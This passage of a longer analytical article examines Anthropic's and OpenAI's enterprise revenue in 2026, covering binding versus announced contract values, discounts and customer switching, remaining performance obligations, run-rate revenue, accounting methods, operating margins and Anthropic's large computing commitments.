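How much a company can eventually spend on agents depends on what limits their work. An engineer who has to read and approve an agent's changes can handle only so many in a day, so spending will level off unless the tasks get longer or the company hires more engineers. A support agent that works alone isn't limited by human review, but it can't answer more enquiries than customers send. Only agents that find useful work for themselves would escape both limits, and their use would be the most likely to continue through the weekend.

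## What large contracts commit customers to

A company that runs thousands of agents this year could run far fewer next year, and its contract determines how much it would still have to pay. Anthropic's customers have committed to pay small sums compared with what they currently spend.

### Announced sums and binding sums

Suppose an insurer and a model developer announce a three-year deal "worth up to $60 million". The insurer buys 2,000 seats at $20 a month each and promises to spend at least $10 million a year on tokens, in return for 15% off list prices. Both sides expect the insurer to spend nearly twice the minimum.

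| Part of the invented contract | Per year | Over three years | Must the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | $0.48 million | $1.44 million | Yes |
| Minimum token spending | $10 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Expected spending above the minimum | $9.52 million | $28.56 million | No |
| Announced value | $20 million | $60 million | About half of it |

The binding sum is $31.4 million. If the insurer can leave without penalty after a year, only $10.5 million is binding, although the announcement could be identical. The developer may also ask the insurer to pay each year's minimum in advance. The tokens then work like prepaid phone credit, and any left unused at the end of the year may expire.

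Real announcements rarely give this breakdown. In June 2025, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, but it committed just under $2 million at the time of the award. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists a multi-year, $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake, covering model access and joint sales, but doesn't give a minimum purchase. Sacra also notes that the consultancy Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, but that number doesn't show what Deloitte pays.

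Anthropic's own purchase commitments are much firmer. An early version of its prospectus listed at least $518 billion of spending on AI infrastructure over ten years, 80% of which it couldn't cancel, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Kahn reported that Anthropic has been trying to reduce this mismatch by offering business customers cheaper tokens in exchange for multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with a fixed minimum spend.

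### Discounts and commitments

In September 2026, The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reported that Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays details from managers at three software firms that buy from both companies. They said large commitments usually get a discount of about 15%. At Anthropic, they said, the discount ends when the customer reaches the contracted amount, and the customer must then negotiate a new agreement or pay more. A customer who goes back to the list price pays about 18% more per token (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

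OpenAI gives customers the rest of the calendar month and all of the next to negotiate before it returns them to list prices. Amazon, Microsoft and Google typically keep applying the discount to spending above the commitment until the agreement ends, according to NPI Financial, which helps large companies negotiate software purchases. Parekh says Anthropic's rule is stricter because the company had the product customers preferred, was short of computing power and wanted high margins before its share offering.

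The rule encourages customers to commit to more, but a 15% discount is a weak incentive. Each dollar the insurer commits buys tokens with a list price of $1.18. If unused tokens expire, the insurer gains 18 cents by using them and loses the dollar if it doesn't. Committing another dollar therefore pays off on average only if the insurer is more than 85% sure (100% minus the discount) of using it. Companies find it hard to predict how much their staff will use agents, so a careful buyer would commit only to what it is nearly certain to use and pay the list price for the rest.

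A 30% discount lowers the threshold to 70%, so it should lead to much larger commitments. *Anthropic Is Offering 30% Discounts to Win Bigger AI Budgets* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic was offering some of its largest customers more than 30% off, and sometimes credits of up to $2,000 per user. To get the biggest discounts, customers must prove that a set share of their AI budget goes to Anthropic. This makes it costly for a customer to give work to a competitor, but by itself it doesn't protect Anthropic if the customer reduces its total AI budget.

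Vendors can discount seats even more steeply. A US bank was considering moving some work from ChatGPT to Claude when OpenAI let it double its accounts to 500 for the same price, about $40,000 a year. That is about $6.67 per account per month, against a usual price of more than $20. If BBVA paid the same rate, its 120,000 licences would bring OpenAI $9.6 million a year, instead of the $36 million implied by the standard business rate. The number of seats in a contract can therefore be a poor guide to revenue.

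### How easily customers can switch

The bank's case comes from 智东西's *曝OpenAI拿下超6.7亿年单！打“骨折”、送额度、配工程师，就为了抢Anthropic客户* (2026), a Chinese-language account of an October report, The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. The largest deal it describes involves Replit, which runs an AI coding platform. Replit bought mainly from Anthropic and planned to continue, but Anthropic wanted a bigger spending commitment before it would extend the existing discount. OpenAI offered more than 30% off, and Replit moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI. Unnamed people with knowledge of the contract said it was worth more than $100 million a year. Replit changed its code in a few hours and adjusted its product in a few days, less time than it had spent negotiating with Anthropic.

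Other software companies have also shifted work between AI suppliers without much trouble. At Rippling, which makes personnel software, Anthropic's models went from handling 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers in May to 18% by late October, while OpenAI's share rose from 16% to 52%. CodeRabbit, a code-review service that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, changed its main supplier from Anthropic to OpenAI within six months.

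Customers also move from OpenAI to Anthropic, so neither company can count on keeping the revenue it earns through OpenRouter. After Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September at lower prices than its predecessor, OpenRouter customers went from spending less on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's to spending about twice as much.

All these buyers have engineers who can swap one model for another. A company like BBVA, whose employees have built more than 20,000 custom GPTs inside ChatGPT, would have far more to rebuild if it switched. Suppliers can also write restrictions into a contract. OpenAI offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off the models it uses for internal product development if it adopted Codex in place of Claude Code and other rivals. DataCamp was still considering the offer when The Information reported it.

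Buying through a cloud company makes switching easier still. Nolan reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Large companies often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider each year, and AI bought through its marketplace can count towards that minimum. Anthropic benefits when customers still have committed money to spend. But a bank that has committed $50 million a year to Amazon usually has no commitment to Anthropic, and could spend the money on storage or a competitor's model instead.

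### Revenue under contract

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are contracted revenue for services a supplier hasn't yet delivered. Anthropic's figure combines deferred revenue, which is mostly money paid in advance, with amounts not yet recognised under contracts customers can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

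The hypothetical insurer's three-year contract, which gives it no right to leave, adds $31.44 million to the developer's RPO at signing. If the insurer spends $14 million on tokens and $0.48 million on seats in the first year, the developer records $14.48 million in revenue, but its RPO falls by only $10.48 million, to $20.96 million. The $4 million above the minimum was never in the RPO because the insurer hadn't promised to spend it.

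Anthropic disclosed RPO of $10.8 billion at the end of June 2026 and $13.8 billion at the end of September, the latter equal to about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Salesforce, which sells mainly subscriptions, had $63.4 billion at the end of January 2025, or about 20 months of revenue. Anthropic's RPO grew 28% in the third quarter while its revenue grew 47%, so customers' commitments had not kept up with their use by September, despite Anthropic's push for longer ones. The larger discounts reported in November may have changed that.

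Sacra puts the payments due under Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases in the 12 months from 30 September at $69.8 billion, about five times the company's remaining performance obligations (RPO). Most customers who pay as they go will probably keep buying, but with RPO this low, Anthropic would have little legal protection if many of them stopped.

RPO is also reliable only if customers can pay. In January 2026, Microsoft said that about 45% of its $625 billion in commercial RPO came from OpenAI, which can pay only if its own revenue grows or investors keep funding it.

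### Spending by existing customers

Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers divided by what those customers paid last year. Suppose three customers each paid a supplier $1 million last year. This year one pays $4 million, another still pays $1 million and the third has left. Retention is $5 million / $3 million, or 167%. Revenue from new customers doesn't count.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of 30 September, according to Rijo. Before the filing, PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Part of the gap could come from how Anthropic calculates retention. If a company began paying $100,000 a month last December, its payments would total $100,000 last year and $1.2 million this year. Comparing the calendar years would give retention of 1,200% even though monthly spending hadn't changed, a problem that comparing the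 same month in both years would avoid. Neither Rijo nor Sacra gives Anthropic's method.

Retention of 900% is still plausible, since Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was 12 times its level a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all customers and compares those two quarters, customers who were already paying in 2025 supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue, or 73%. Most of the growth would then have come from existing customers spending more.

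Retention can't stay this high for long, but Anthropic's valuation doesn't require it to. If retention were 140% every year and Anthropic won no new customers, its revenue would grow from $68 billion to $366 billion in five years, close to the $387 billion needed to justify the IPO price under the base assumptions. With 120% retention, revenue would reach only $169 billion.

PitchBook considered Anthropic's customer retention more dependable than that of consumer AI businesses, whose retention it called "behavioral rather than contractual". Anthropic's prospectus, published later, undermines this distinction because many of its business customers can leave at short notice. OpenAI doesn't have to publish its retention or RPO until it files publicly to list its shares.

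### Customers who spend over $1 million

The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $1 million a year has grown quickly, but the published counts use two different measures. The first two counts in the table come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the third from Parekh, and the last from the prospectus, as reported in Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026).

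| Date | What the count measures | Above $1 million | Above $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Annualised spending | 500 | Not given |
| Early April 2026 | Annualised spending | More than 1,000 | Not given |
| June 2026 | Actual total over 12 months | More than 1,000 | More than 100 |
| September 2026 | Actual total over 12 months | More than 1,900 | About 250 |

On an annualised basis, a customer that spends $84,000 in one month counts as a $1 million customer. The 12-month count is stricter, so comparing April with September probably understates the growth. On the same basis, the number of customers above $1 million rose by roughly 90% between June and September, and the number above $10 million more than doubled.

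The 12-month count reacts slowly to a change in spending. A customer that starts spending $150,000 a month in January and stays at that level will pass $1 million in July. The count could therefore keep rising for several months after customers stop increasing their spending.

More than 11,900 customers, including those above $1 million, generated at least $100,000 each in revenue over the year to September. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as "organisations and prosumers", so some are individuals who buy for serious or professional use. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of about $230 each, roughly the cost of a $20 monthly subscription for a year.

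Later evidence points against Futurum Group's interpretation of the large accounts as a sign of "pricing power and genuine stickiness". Replit was spending enough to sign a $100 million contract but still left because of the price. Within two months of reports that Anthropic was strictly enforcing a 15% discount, the company was offering some large buyers discounts twice that size.

### Dependence on a few buyers

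Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to the company's prospectus, which Reuters saw before publication and 程 cites. That was about $550 million from each. Anthropic didn't name them, but some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding products that offer Claude alongside other developers' models.

The dependence has since decreased. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together supplied about 25%. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% in the third quarter, which leaves 21% for the top five. Their share in the first half must therefore have been about 29% to average 25% over the nine months. The top five still spent more in dollars, about $3.6 billion in the third quarter compared with an average of $2.4 billion per quarter in the first half.

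*AI交易裂缝扩大*, by 许, reports an estimate that seems to contradict this trend. The data company YipitData found that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. This can't be true of all 40 million customers, because the 11,900 largest, about 0.03% of the total, supplied 74% of revenue over the year, and the top 1% must have supplied at least that much. The estimate could be right for a narrower group, such as businesses whose payments YipitData can track. Among Ramp's customers, spending is even more concentrated, with 1% of businesses supplying 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the group. Heavy spenders as a group could also have supplied a growing share of Anthropic's revenue while the share from its five largest customers fell.

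The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from its top customers has fallen so far as other customers have joined. Investors can reasonably consider the early concentration normal, because the first big buyers of a new product are the companies with the most use for it. But revenue would also look less concentrated if Anthropic lost a top customer, for example if Meta or Cursor, which Parekh names among the biggest, replaced Claude with its own model. Meta develops its own models, and Cursor has built one, Composer 2.5, on an open Chinese model.

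### Revenue that depends on venture funding

Many AI start-ups spend more than they earn, so investors fund part of what they pay for tokens. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant. It collects $100 million a year from subscribers, pays a model developer $90 million for tokens and spends $60 million on staff and other costs. Venture capital firms cover the $50 million loss because they expect the start-up to become much bigger. If the firms stop, the start-up has to raise its prices, limit its subscribers' use or find a cheaper model. The developer could lose the whole $90 million if the start-up switched to another developer's model, even though most of that money came from subscribers.

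The developer might also keep much of this revenue if the start-up closed, because its subscribers would still want a coding assistant and some would buy one directly from the developer. The loss would be more lasting if subscribers had used so much only because investors were funding low prices.

Some investors own shares in both an AI start-up and its model supplier. According to 许, the investment firm Coatue co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for Cursor's parent company in November 2025 and a $30 billion round for Anthropic three months later. Cursor's spending on Claude tokens becomes revenue for Anthropic, which supports the value of Coatue's Anthropic shares.

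This loop exists, but it is too small to explain Anthropic's growth. Even if Cursor had spent the entire $2.3 billion on Claude within a year, that would have been less than 7% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the year to September. Cursor also has paying subscribers, whom this account of the loop leaves out. Anthropic invests in other companies too, but EconoTimes reported that the filing describes their carrying value as not material.

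A broader fall in start-up funding would be more serious than any single loop. According to Ramp data reported by 许, venture-backed start-ups spend $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as private equity-owned companies. Investors also influence which supplier start-ups choose. Atomicwork, which automates IT support, began training new engineers on Codex after receiving free credits from OpenAI and Khosla Ventures, an OpenAI investor. Its chief executive still expected to spend about $2 million on Claude Code, compared with nearly $300,000 on Codex.

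Anthropic's third quarter suggests what might happen when heavy spenders pause. Its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) linked the slowdown to the heaviest spenders among Ramp's customers. Kharazian's separate analysis found that most of the top 1% are venture-backed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reported that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is less than half of the $1.4 billion difference between the two increases, so weaker growth in use probably contributed too.

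Anthropic may also have to give up revenue from customers who break its rules. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least as much as an average top-five customer spent. Some of those customers may comply and stay, but Anthropic has warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

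## Enterprise revenue, how it is counted and what remains after costs

Parekh reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. In an announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company put its revenue at the end of 2025 at about $9 billion. Both figures are accurate. The first is the total of twelve months' sales, while the second projects the latest sales over a whole year. AI companies usually publicise the second kind of figure, which is very different from the profit that shareholders hope for.

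### Run-rate revenue

The $9 billion is run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. If a supplier sells $100 million in January and its sales grow 10% a month, it sells $285 million in December, which gives a run rate of $3.4 billion (12 × $285 million). Its actual revenue for the year is only $2.1 billion, because it sold less in the earlier months. The run rate is therefore 1.6 times the year's revenue, and it would be 2.25 times if sales grew 20% a month.

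A run rate therefore overstates past revenue most when a company is growing fastest. It can still be a cautious estimate of next year's revenue, since the supplier will earn $3.4 billion if its sales stay at December's level. But sales might not hold at a company like Anthropic, because most of its customers can cut their use at short notice.

According to a leaked description of Anthropic's run-rate formula, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription revenue by 12. If a customer spends an extra $10 million on a one-off project in October, Anthropic's revenue rises by $10 million and its run rate by $130 million. OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

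The choice of measure changes how expensive Anthropic's shares look. The latest run rate in the table comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and the last column uses the 3 December valuation of $2.2 trillion.

| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Price paid per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | $478 |
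| Year to September 2026 | $35 billion | $63 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | $32 |
| Run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | $27 |

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in roughly the first three months of 2026. It reached $47 billion in May, a reported $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October. It grew 25% in the last three of those months. At that pace, revenue would grow about 140% in a year, still far more than the 42% a year that the IPO price requires under the base assumptions.

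OpenAI's quarterly revenue, by contrast, could soon make the company look healthier than it is. Its revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and its run rate was about $50 billion a year at the end of September. That implies revenue of roughly $4.2 billion in September and an average of $2.9 billion in July and August. If the run rate stays flat through December, as it did in October and November, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion. OpenAI could then announce 25% growth over the previous quarter even though its monthly revenue had not grown since September.

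### Who records the customer's payment

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they count sales made through cloud companies. When a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue (gross counting), while OpenAI, for some partners, counts only the remaining $80 (net counting). If the developer's other costs are $65, it makes $15 either way, but its margin is 15% under gross counting and 19% under net counting. At 25 times revenue, an investor would value the same business at $2,500 under gross counting and $2,000 under net counting.

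Both methods comply with US accounting rules. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

This difference explains why OpenAI's revenue seemed to shrink in the autumn. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion. According to Mills, the higher figure was OpenAI's sales restated by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the companies directly. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, correctly describes the later figure as $20 billion short of what OpenAI had told investors, but OpenAI hadn't lost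 any customers or sales in between.

The size of the correction suggests that OpenAI's partners keep a large part of what customers pay them. About half of OpenAI's $50 billion comes from consumers, most of whom presumably pay it directly. Sales through partners are therefore at most $45 billion of the $70 billion total, and the $20 billion that OpenAI excludes is at least 44% of those sales. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the change of method accounts for the whole $20 billion. Anthropic's partners seem to keep only about 12% to 20%, since they handle nearly half of its revenue and net counting would lower its total by 6% to 10%.

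A second $70 billion figure has added to the confusion. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. This forecast probably used OpenAI's own method of counting revenue. It is consistent with the internal target that OpenAI missed in November, which works out to about $62 billion. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have to increase its run rate by 40% in December alone. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall in growth to the reception of OpenAI's newest model.

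### The two companies together

A developer can grow by taking customers from a competitor, without adding to the industry's total revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, therefore adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates together.

| Date | Combined run rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
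| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion |
| End of October 2026 | About $131 billion |

The last row adds Anthropic's $81 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion. Combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. At its pace up to August 2026, it would have grown 7.5-fold over a full year, but at the pace since then it would only double or triple. There were already signs of slowing in August, according to You and Bye. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

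The total also mixes the two ways of counting. October's figure would be about $125 billion if both companies used OpenAI's method and about $151 billion if both used Anthropic's.

The burst of growth may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for everyday work in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue had a similar burst after it launched ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold to an annualised $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed, with revenue tripling in 2024. You and Bye argue that the outlook depends on whether growth comes from better models or from more companies adopting existing ones. Adoption slows after a few years as fewer potential customers remain, but better models could start new waves of adoption, for example if agents became able to do most office work. The slowdown since August is consistent with the coding wave maturing before a new one has begun, but a few months of data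 can't rule out a temporary pause.

### The size of the market

Menlo Ventures estimates that by September 2026 businesses were spending $177 billion a year to deploy generative AI, up from $33 billion a year earlier and $8.5 billion in 2024. The September figure is a run rate, so total spending for 2026 will be much lower.

Menlo's estimate draws on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers, which the polling company Morning Consult ran between 8 and 26 September, according to the Chinese newspaper report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). A survey of that size can show how companies divide their budgets, but it is a weak basis for a worldwide total because a few very large spenders account for much of the money and a small sample will probably miss them. Menlo also has a stake in Anthropic, which gives it an interest in a high estimate.

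Menlo assigns $122.7 billion of the total to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and this part can be compared with the developers' own figures. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was probably about $75 billion, judging by the figures for July and October. About 85% of its revenue came from business customers in mid-2026, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital. That share would put Anthropic's business run rate at about $64 billion. OpenAI's business revenue was about $25 billion by its own accounting method, or up to $45 billion by Anthropic's. For Menlo's figure to be right, Google would have to account for the remaining $14 billion to $34 billion.

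The lower end is more believable, since Menlo puts Google's share of business API spending at only 9%, compared with 55% for Anthropic. So Menlo's estimate is roughly consistent with the companies' figures if it includes everything customers paid cloud companies for OpenAI's models.

Exponential View, which publishes research on technology, put the generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June, and You and Bye say its estimate was approaching $200 billion by August. That estimate includes consumer revenue, which Menlo leaves out. Adding about $36 billion of consumer revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic to Menlo's total gives $213 billion for September, which is close to Exponential View's estimate given how fast the market is growing.

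Exponential View removes duplicates, which arise when a software firm buys tokens to run its own product and both it and the model developer record the money as revenue. Menlo's figures allow an estimate of how much could be counted twice. Businesses spend $77.3 billion on AI applications, of which about $40 billion goes to the leading developers' own coding agents and chatbots, leaving under $38 billion for other software firms. If those firms spend 30% of their revenue on tokens, and Menlo's total includes both payments, it counts $11 billion twice, or 6% of the total. If they spend 90%, like the loss-making coding start-up in the last section, the duplication reaches $34 billion, or 19%.

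### Business and consumer revenue

OpenAI used to depend mainly on consumers for revenue. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that its business revenue doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that by September business and consumer sales each supplied about half of the total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts the business share at more than half, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

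If business customers supplied $5 billion of the third quarter's $10 billion in revenue, they had supplied $2.5 billion of the second quarter's $6.7 billion. On those figures, consumer revenue rose only from $4.2 billion to $5 billion, and businesses accounted for about three quarters of the growth. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, so consumer revenue of $25 billion a year is at most $250 per user, close to the $240 a year that a $20 monthly subscription costs. Advertising adds little, since OpenAI said in August that ads were bringing in $1 billion a year.

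If Anthropic's business share is still 85%, businesses supply about $94 billion of the two companies' combined $131 billion. The line between business and consumer revenue is imprecise, because a freelancer who buys a personal subscription for work may count as a consumer, and a start-up that resells Claude to the public counts as a business.

### Training and inference

Developers need computing power for two purposes, training and inference. Training builds a model, and the developer pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference is running the finished model to answer customers' requests, so its cost rises and falls with use.

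Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month. It spends $35 million on inference, $40 million on training its next model, and $20 million on staff and everything else, which leaves a profit of $5 million. If customers use the models 20% more, revenue rises to $120 million and inference to $42 million, and profit more than triples to $18 million. If customers use them 20% less, revenue falls to $80 million and inference to $28 million, and the developer loses $8 million. It can cut training spending to avoid the loss, but its next model may then be worse than its competitors'.

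Menlo Ventures estimates that developers spend $102.5 billion a year building models. It divides its $177 billion figure for business spending by that amount to get $1.70 of revenue per dollar of development, and presents this as evidence that the investment is already paying back. But revenue isn't profit, and only about $1.20 of the $1.70 goes to the leading developers. If inference takes 35% of that, as in the example, 78 cents remain to cover a dollar of training as well as staff. Consumer revenue would narrow the gap. On these figures, the industry might be close to paying for its own research, but the $1.70 doesn't show that it already does.

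### Anthropic's operating margin

Anthropic's spending on computing has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. Parekh reports that the company spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, its computing costs quadrupled, but its revenue grew almost 15-fold.

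| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Operating margin | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −35% | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $974 million | 8% | 19% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$567 million | −3% | 15% |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a preliminary adjusted margin of 11% for the third quarter. The amended prospectus raised it to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

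Anthropic says the third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term agreements and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The computing explains why the adjusted margin fell, but the swing from profit to loss came from items that the adjusted figure leaves out. Those items grew by about $1.8 billion, more than the $1.5 billion swing, while adjusted profit rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. In the third quarter, the excluded items were $1.07 billion of stock-based pay and $1.96 billion of non-cash donations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026).

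Investors have good reason to treat pay in shares and donations differently. If Anthropic stopped paying staff in shares, it would probably have to raise wages, but it could reduce or stop the donations without harming the business. Excluding only the donations gives an operating margin of 8% in the third quarter. That is probably the fairest estimate of Anthropic's current profitability, and it is about a third of the 25% after-tax margin that the base valuation assumes.

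### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue of $16.3 billion. Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to the rising value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares, when the company is worth $100 billion. The company's value then rises to $300 billion. The investor now has a claim to shares worth $3 billion, so the company records a debt of $3 billion and a loss of $2 billion. No cash leaves the company, and it records the loss only because investors have become more optimistic about it.

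A further $8.8 billion came from a similar revaluation of agreements to sell such notes. Without the two charges, Anthropic would have roughly broken even. The charges reflect a cost to the other shareholders, because the lenders will get shares worth far more than they paid. But a fully diluted share count should already include those shares, so an investor who uses that count and also subtracts the $80.7 billion would be counting the same cost twice.

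Anthropic's results look better on a cash basis. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable on this basis. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money.

However, operating cash flow normally excludes spending on buildings and equipment, and Anthropic is starting to build its own infrastructure. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks the company has used capital efficiently but that this move will test it, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

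### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Its adjusted margin still improved, from −150% to −109%, because revenue grew faster than the loss. These figures imply that costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including it brings OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter to $13.5 billion, which Landymore notes is more than Anthropic has ever lost from operations. The companies' different methods of counting revenue explain little of the gap between their losses. If Anthropic's method raised OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40%, to $14 billion, the adjusted loss would still be 78% of revenue.

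Part of the gap probably comes from ChatGPT's free users, whose questions require computing power but bring in only a little advertising money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also been cutting prices to win business customers. The loss could narrow next quarter even if sales stay flat. If revenue were $12.5 billion and costs stayed at the third quarter's level, the adjusted loss would be $8.4 billion.

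### Computing that Anthropic has promised to buy

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October listed about $800 billion of commitments to buy or lease computing power. Parekh counts about $161 billion in five-year leases for systems that use Google's chips and about $115 billion for Google's cloud service. Total commitments rose to $895.4 billion in the amended filing a week later and then to $900.9 billion. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

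Anthropic signs long agreements because, it says, computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more". If it costs 50% more, capacity priced at $100 under a long agreement would cost $150 at short notice. Anthropic would owe the $100 whether or not it needed the capacity, but would pay the $150 only if it did, so committing is cheaper on average when the chance of needing the capacity is above two thirds. In the third quarter Anthropic had committed to too little capacity and paid extra, but it will have committed to too much if growth slows.

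MarketWatch reports that $447.5 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030. The table compares the $447.5 billion with what Anthropic's total revenue would be from October 2026 to the end of 2030 if it grew steadily from its third-quarter level.

| Revenue growth per year | Total revenue to the end of 2030 | Committed payments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $290 billion | 155% |
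| 20% | $450 billion | 100% |
| 42%, as the IPO price requires | $700 billion | 64% |
| 57% | $930 billion | 48% |
| 75% | $1,280 billion | 35% |

Anthropic has therefore ordered computing for faster growth than its IPO price requires. If revenue grows 42% a year, the payments will take 64% of it. Revenue would have to grow 57% a year to keep them at 48%, the share that computing took in Anthropic's most profitable quarter. At 20% growth, which would be excellent for most companies of this size, the payments would take all of its revenue. Anthropic is not yet in trouble, because October's run rate was ahead of every row in the table.

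The pressure should ease after 2030 unless Anthropic signs more agreements, which it probably will. The remaining payments run until 2045 and average about $30 billion a year, or 8% of the $387 billion in revenue that the base assumptions require by 2031. Existing commitments could cause years of thin profits or losses and still allow a 25% margin in 2031.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up. It could spend that much, because the payments due by then plus those outside the stated total could slightly exceed $600 billion. But an 11% drop seems too small if revenue fell far behind.

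Anthropic could probably pay its bills even if growth stopped. If revenue stayed at October's $81 billion a year through 2030, and costs other than computing stayed at their second-quarter level of about $20 billion a year, the company would spend roughly $190 billion more than it earned. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its IPO added about $81 billion. It would survive by using up most of its investors' money, and people who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation would lose most of their investment.

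OpenAI is less able to withstand a pause. At the start of 2026 it had committed to buy about $280 billion from Microsoft alone, judging by its share of Microsoft's contracted revenue, and it was already making large losses when the autumn stall began. The $20 billion it has been trying to raise would cover less than six months of adjusted losses at the third quarter's rate. 金融界 points out that operating losses aren't the same as cash use, so the money may last longer. But Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete the round even after lowering its target.

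## Falling prices and growing use

In the autumn of 2026, the businesses that Ramp tracks bought many more tokens but spent hardly any more on AI, because prices fell almost as fast as use grew. AI companies' revenue rises only if use grows faster than prices fall.

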